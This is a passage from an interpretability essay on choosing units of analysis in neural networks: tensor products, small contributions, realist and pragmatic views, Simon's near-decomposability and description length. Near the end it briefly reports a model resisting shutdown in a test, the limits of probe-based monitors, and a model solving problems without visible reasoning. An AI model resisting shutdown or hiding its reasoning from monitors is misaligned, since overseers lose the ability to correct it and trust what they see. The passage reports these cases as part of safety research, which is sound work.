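Word order causes a different problem for a list of features. If a sentence's representation were the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. The network must also represent which word is the subject and which is the object.

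McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested an old proposal from cognitive science called the tensor product representation. Each word, or filler, has a vector *f*, and each position, or role, has a vector *r*. Multiplying every entry of *f* by every entry of *r* gives a grid of numbers for the pair, and the grids for all pairs are added up. A linear map *W* and a constant *b* then turn the total into an activation:

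activation = *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

For example, let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" be (3, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). The plain sum of the two words is (4, 3) in either order. If we leave out the verb and include the roles, "cats chase dogs" becomes a grid with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). The first column is the subject and the second is the object, so "dogs chase cats" gives the same grid with its columns swapped.

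In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues reported fitting this equation to the representations of small trained networks and seven large language models. When they replaced the networks' own vectors with those the equation produced, behaviour changed little or not at all. They could also edit the roles. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

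An SAE could represent the same information with a separate latent for every pair, such as "cats as subject". With 1,000 words and 10 roles, that would take 10,000 latents instead of 1,010 vectors. The list would be accurate, because the equation gives each pair its own direction, but it would hide how the directions are related and so wouldn't predict a pair that the SAE had never seen. McCoy and colleagues' equation can predict unseen pairs. When they left out all sentences with "scientist" as the subject, it still worked on those sentences.

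The researchers choose the fillers and roles before fitting the equation, so a good fit doesn't rule out other schemes. Fillers and roles are also discrete units, but a flat list of their combinations is misleading here. A researcher might notice the problem when latents form a grid of words and positions in which some entries predict the others.

### Contributions too small to list

When we list only the active parts of a network, we assume that the rest do nothing. Suppose a model's score for a word is the sum of one contribution of 5 and 1,000 contributions of magnitude 0.01. A cut-off of 0.05 leaves only the contribution of 5 on the list. The small contributions typically add up to about 0.3 in magnitude if their signs are random, and can be ignored, but if they all have the same sign, they add up to 10 in magnitude, twice the listed contribution.

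*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposes a model into subcomponents. Removing all those rated as unimportant made the model's predictions noticeably worse, and the paper accepts that these "inactive" parts are somewhat involved in the computation. It defends leaving them out because a much shorter description still makes good predictions in almost all the cases people care about.

The cut-off is partly a choice, since a higher one gives a shorter but less accurate description. The researchers suggest replacing the yes-or-no ratings with a scale that measures how accurate a description must be before it has to include a given part. The same decomposition could then give both a short, rough description and a longer, more accurate one.

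Contributions that cancel make the number of parts that matter even less certain. Suppose two parts add 6 and 4 to a word's score, 100 others add 0.5 each, and another 100 subtract 0.5 each. The total is 10, and by net effect the two large parts account for all of it. But removing the 100 negative parts would raise the score to 60. By absolute size, the contributions add up to 110, and it takes 180 parts to reach 90% of that.

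Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counted single MLP neurons and attention channels in eighteen language models. Each prediction depended on 3,000 to 200,000 of these components by absolute size, but only dozens by net effect. In the main model, which has the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, 53 components supplied 90% of a typical prediction's net score. Eight were enough to produce the same token when all other components at that position were set to zero, whereas eight random components never did so in 115 tests.

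This is good evidence that a short list of components can identify what decides a prediction. However, the test left the computation at earlier positions intact and required only that the top token stay the same, not the probabilities. Oskin also found that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of the layer's input, whatever the model is about to predict. All the components contribute to this part, including those not on the list.

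A small net effect is ambiguous even for a single neuron. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) traces the separate paths from a neuron to the output. Some neurons with a small net effect had only weak paths, while others had strong positive and negative paths that cancelled. A cut-off on the net effect treats both kinds as inactive, but blocking some of the paths from the second kind could have a large effect.

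To detect graded participation, a researcher can sort the parts by the size of their contributions. If the sizes fall gradually, without a gap, any cut-off is arbitrary, and the number of "active" parts depends as much on the cut-off as on the network. The researcher can also remove the small parts one at a time and then all together. A large difference between the two results means that the list of active parts leaves out something important.

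### Why researchers still use discrete units

The strongest practical argument for discrete units is that software can find them without being told what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line-breaking without a dictionary, by training classifiers and swapping activations, and made little progress. They didn't know that the model represents the count and the line width separately, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. They learned both facts from the dictionary's latents and could then look for the curves. That search took a lot of work, and it was possible only because they could measure the count for every token. Nobody has a comparable measure for most of what a language model represents.

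Discrete units also often predict what an intervention will do. The ten count latents reproduce nearly the whole curve, so a careful edit to several of them should have much the same effect as moving along it. For some purposes, discrete units are preferable. Someone checking that a model breaks lines correctly can test one case in each latent's range instead of all 150 counts, as long as the model behaves consistently within each range.

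A manifold can also count as one larger unit. Bhalla and colleagues argue that geometric objects, and not only directions, should be the basic units of interpretability. They tried to assemble these objects from existing latents by finding which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other, after adjusting for how often each one is active. Exclusion matters because two latents that cover different parts of one curve may never be active at once. In Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and it found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the similarity of their vectors didn't separate the manifolds in their comparison.

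That comparison covered only three manifolds with three latents each. Bhalla and colleagues consider the method unreliable because many latents respond to more than one thing, and they describe it as a workaround until there is a tool that looks for manifolds directly. Even with such a tool, researchers would still need interventions to show which parts of a manifold the network uses together, because the model that tracked the largest number used one direction of its curve for order and the rest for identity.

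## Does the right size of unit depend on the purpose?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of character count can be described as one curve or as ten latents, and both descriptions help predict where the model breaks a line. Researchers disagree about what such cases show. Realists hold that training leaves definite mechanisms in a network and that a good method would find them, whatever their size. Pragmatists accept a unit of any size if it serves the task. A middle view holds that units are real relative to a stated level of detail, as organs and cells are both real parts of a body.

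### What realists expect to find

Olah suggests defining features as the "independent units" that make up a network's representation, whether or not people understand them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applies a similar idea to weights. When many features share a small space, some become linked by accident, and these links are useless or even harmful. Turner and colleagues hope to identify and remove these "interference weights", which would leave only the circuits that training favoured. This goal assumes that some weights belong to a mechanism and others are by-products.

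Realists disagree about what the mechanisms are. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that they are mostly the network's own neurons. Researchers once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, which he attributes to its architecture and weak tools. He finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the model's size and training data unchanged. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise describe neurons in language models as sparse and predictable units. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, instead holds that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations. So realism alone doesn't determine which criterion to use, and a neuron that is easy to describe may still share its function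 with others.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a realist theory that makes predictions. They suppose that every activation is a sum of at most *K* vectors from a set of *M*, which they call atoms. They prove that, under certain conditions, any other dictionary that describes the activations exactly must have more entries or need more of them at once, which would give the atoms a definite size. For example, a dictionary with fewer than *M* entries needs at least 2*K* of them on some inputs.

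The conditions are demanding, because every combination of *K* atoms must occur and their strengths must vary freely. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, a dictionary with an entry for "blue square" needed only one active entry, because blue and square always had the same strength. If objects could be strongly blue but barely square, that entry alone would no longer be enough. Peng and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't prove that atoms exist.

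They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents, while a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance shared at most 15% of its directions, and usually none. In three hierarchies, including places and species, some broad latents disappeared as the SAEs grew and then returned in still larger ones. These results are good evidence against the idea that larger SAEs only split broad units into narrow ones. They also mean that units of several sizes can coexist, so even a successful realist theory may not give one right size. However, agreement between SAEs doesn't show that a network computes with the latents they share.

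Another realist answer is that a unit is whatever training strengthens or weakens as a whole. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began with this view, picturing circuits that compete to survive training, but came to see the boundaries of a circuit as the main problem. Applying this view requires already knowing where one circuit ends.

### Judging a unit by its use

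The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind became pragmatists partly because of their experience with SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they explain that they spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, and learned little about whether the latents were useful. They learned more from tasks with a measurable result. Contrary to their expectations, classifiers built on a few latents mostly didn't work better on unfamiliar inputs. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget things, but they were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

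The team's claim is about how to spend research effort. It doesn't deny that networks contain mechanisms, and it can't rule out that more ambitious work will succeed. One commenter on the post objects that expecting every project to have a near-term use steers researchers away from important discoveries. Even so, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it used to focus mainly on decomposing models into components and now favours work likely to help safety within 18 months, as well as studies at other levels of abstraction.

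*ESSI* (2026), a method for finding visual concepts in an SAE, uses a task to set the size of the unit. It ranks the latents for a concept and trains a classifier on the first few. It keeps the smallest number of latents that reaches 95% of the accuracy of a classifier trained on every latent, up to a maximum of 64. A target of 99% could give a larger unit for the same concept in the same network.

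### Parts relative to a phenomenon

Philosophers of science have a reason to resist both positions. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner draw on an account in which a mechanism consists of organised parts that together produce some phenomenon. What counts as a part therefore depends on the phenomenon, but whether the part helps produce it is a matter of fact. A complete mathematical description of a language model would include every part but would not explain the model's behaviour in a particular context.

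Their account of causes also depends on grain. One variable directly causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second while all other variables in a given list stay fixed. If the list contains both a group of neurons and each neuron in the group, nobody can change the group while holding its members fixed, so the test works at one grain at a time.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend that researchers choose a unit based on the phenomenon, but treat that choice as a hypothesis that evidence from neighbouring levels can overturn. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the other neurons still carry the information without it, and one who finds a pattern across many neurons should check whether a few of them are enough to explain the behaviour.

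### Rooms and cubicles

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon explained how a system can have real parts at several levels. He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and each room contains cubicles with thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room reach nearly the same temperature within hours, while differences between rooms take days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures.

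Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly and the parts interact weakly with one another. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their overall state. A feedforward network doesn't settle over time like this, so the closest counterpart to a part is a group of neurons whose effect on the rest of the network can be predicted from a summary of the group.

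Suppose the building has eight cubicles in three rooms, and heat flows at a rate of 10 between cubicles in the same room and 0.1 between cubicles in neighbouring rooms. To count the units, we choose a threshold ε and put two cubicles in the same unit if links stronger than ε connect them.

- With ε above 10, there are eight units.
- With ε between 0.1 and 10, there are three.
- With ε below 0.1, there is one.

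The number of units is therefore undefined until someone chooses a threshold, but the choice isn't arbitrary, because any threshold across a hundredfold range gives three units. If the rates were spread evenly between 0.1 and 10, almost every change in ε would change the count, and no level would stand out. Simon calls near-decomposability a strong property that very few conceivable systems have.

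Neural networks may not be nearly decomposable. In Filan and colleagues' small image classifiers, most of the weight attached to an average cluster connected it to the rest of the network. Simon noticed that economies are nearly decomposable except for consumption, which has strong links to most other sectors. The 90 neurons that Llama needs for every task seem to be a similar exception.

Simon expected most complex systems to have this structure because they evolve faster from stable pieces. A watchmaker who builds a 1,000-part watch in one go loses all his work at each interruption. With a 1% chance of interruption per part, he takes about 4,000 times as long as one who builds stable pieces of about ten parts. This argument is weaker for networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and a half-trained network doesn't fall apart. Simon also raised the possibility that systems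 look hierarchical because people fail to notice or understand those that aren't, which should worry realists.

The number of features found in a network can depend on the sparsity penalty used to find them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. Its small test networks had 64 hidden neurons and a task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features. With a penalty of 0.1 or somewhat more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing, and with a penalty of 10 the features disappeared. The plateau suggests a natural count of units, but the known limit helped to show which penalties were reasonable, and no such limit is known for large language models.

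### The shortest description

Minimum description length is a proposed way to fix the grain. Among the descriptions that are accurate enough, it selects the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied it to SAEs by imagining that someone has to send a layer's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once. For each activation, the sender then lists the active latents and their strengths. Naming one of *D* latents takes log₂ *D* bits and giving its strength takes *B* bits, so an activation with *K* active latents costs about

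*K*(*B* + log₂ *D*)

A larger dictionary usually lowers *K*, but it takes more bits to send, and identifying each latent also takes more bits. Suppose three dictionaries reconstruct 768-dimensional activations equally well, and every number takes 7 bits. Each dictionary vector then takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. The last two columns add each input's share of the bits needed to send the dictionary.

| Latents | Active per input | Bits to describe one input | Total per input, for 100,000 inputs | Total per input, for 10 million inputs |
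|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40 | 40 × (7 + 10) = 680 | 735 | 681 |
| 16,384 | 20 | 20 × (7 + 14) = 420 | 1,301 | 429 |
| 1,048,576 | 18 | 18 × (7 + 20) = 486 | 56,857 | 1,050 |

The largest dictionary uses two fewer active latents than the middle one, but it needs six more bits to identify each of the remaining 18. The middle dictionary is best for 10 million inputs and the smallest is best for 100,000, with the crossover at about 318,000 inputs. Even this criterion determines the right size of unit only after someone decides how much data to describe. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself because they become negligible when there is enough data.

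For a published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active at a time, the paper's formula gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 activations directly. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one entry is active at a time. The paper reports 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but its own formula gives about 2,006. The SAE's advantage over this dictionary is therefore much smaller than reported, and the SAE also loses 7% of the variance. The stronger reason to reject the dictionary of texts is its size.

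They also trained SAEs of different widths on handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Wide SAEs with few active latents learned something close to whole digits, while narrow ones with many active latents learned small fragments. The SAE that gave the shortest description was in between, with latents for pen strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging, though the SAEs were trained on the images themselves, not on a network's activations.

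The criterion can also decide whether a latent for a combination is worth having. Sparsity always favours adding a latent for "blue square", but description length can go either way. If a latent is active with probability *p*, recording whether it is active takes an average of

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. Suppose blue and square each occur in 10% of activations. If they are independent, both occur in 1%. Two latents then cost 0.94 bits, and three (for blue only, square only and both) cost 0.95, so the extra latent isn't worth having. If both occur together in 8% of activations, two latents still cost 0.94 bits but three cost only 0.69.

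### A description of what, and in which language?

These figures favor one grain over the other only because the code encodes each latent separately. A different code could use the fact that no two of the three latents are ever active together, or that blue usually comes with square. Both dictionaries would then need the same number of bits, 0.94 in the first case and 0.68 in the second, because each list determines the other.

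Ayonrinde and colleagues count each latent separately because people can't keep track of how thousands of latents interact, and so need to understand each one alone. That is a good reason when the explanation is meant for people, but it makes the size of the units depend partly on human memory. The researchers also consider a code arranged as a tree, in which "bird" can be active only when "animal" is. This code is shorter than a flat list with separate latents for birds and for other animals. It also gives different units, because "animal" stays active for birds.

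The answer changes again if the aim is to describe weights. A matrix with 768 rows and columns contains 589,824 numbers, and a rank-one subcomponent takes 1,536, so more than 384 subcomponents take more numbers than the matrix. A matrix of full rank needs at least 768 subcomponents, which take at least twice as many numbers as the original. The decomposition can still give a much shorter account of what the network does on one input if only 20 of the subcomponents matter for that input.

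Still larger units may be better for describing the whole computation. The network that adds by approximating an integral has 512 neurons, but in a language that includes integrals, one formula covers all the neurons that share a frequency. Simon made the same point with the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, which never ends as a list but follows the short rule "add 2". Minimum description length is useful for comparing dictionaries of the same kind, but using it to choose between a list of latents, a tree and an integral requires deciding which of them the language may contain.

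### Watching, removing and predicting

If the right size of unit depends on the purpose, the purpose should determine the criteria for a unit. A developer who only wants to monitor a capability needs a signal that is present whenever the model uses the capability, including in rare and unfamiliar forms. The unit doesn't have to be small or unique. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers that read a property from the activations.

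The signal still needs some connection to what the model does. Millière and Buckner compare a classifier to a device that reads a word from the ripples after someone throws block letters into a pond. The device may work, but the pond doesn't use the word. A monitor that relies on such a signal can fail when the capability appears without it. Average accuracy is also a poor guide, because it can hide gaps like those absorption leaves.

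Removing a capability requires much more of a unit, which has to include every part that could do the job and little that other abilities need. Hu, Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant brain area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered with help from the other side. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the movement was due. Someone who wants to stop the activity should therefore treat the two sides as one unit, even though explaining the recovery requires treating them as two.

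Attention heads can compensate for one another in a similar way. Unwanted damage is also hard to rule out, because good performance on ordinary text doesn't show that the rest of the model is intact. Bushnaq suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might change its usual predictions only slightly, because the remaining 5% could handle the common cases.

To predict behaviour on new inputs, researchers need units fine enough to separate causes that usually occur together. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that may refuse a request because it detects toxicity, or merely because the request mentions a particular demographic group. A single unit for "reasons to refuse" would predict both kinds of refusal on familiar data, but it couldn't predict what happens when a harmless request mentions the group. Researchers also need to know how the units depend on one another, which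 isn't necessary for monitoring.

However, finer units aren't always better for prediction. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm a circuit carries out stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, while the components carrying it out changed. Predictions about a future model should therefore be based on the steps of the algorithm, though edits to the current model should still target particular heads.

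Sometimes we can predict a model's behavior without identifying units inside it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down in a test, the DeepMind team read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction came first. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This approach works only if models write down the reasoning that matters, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.
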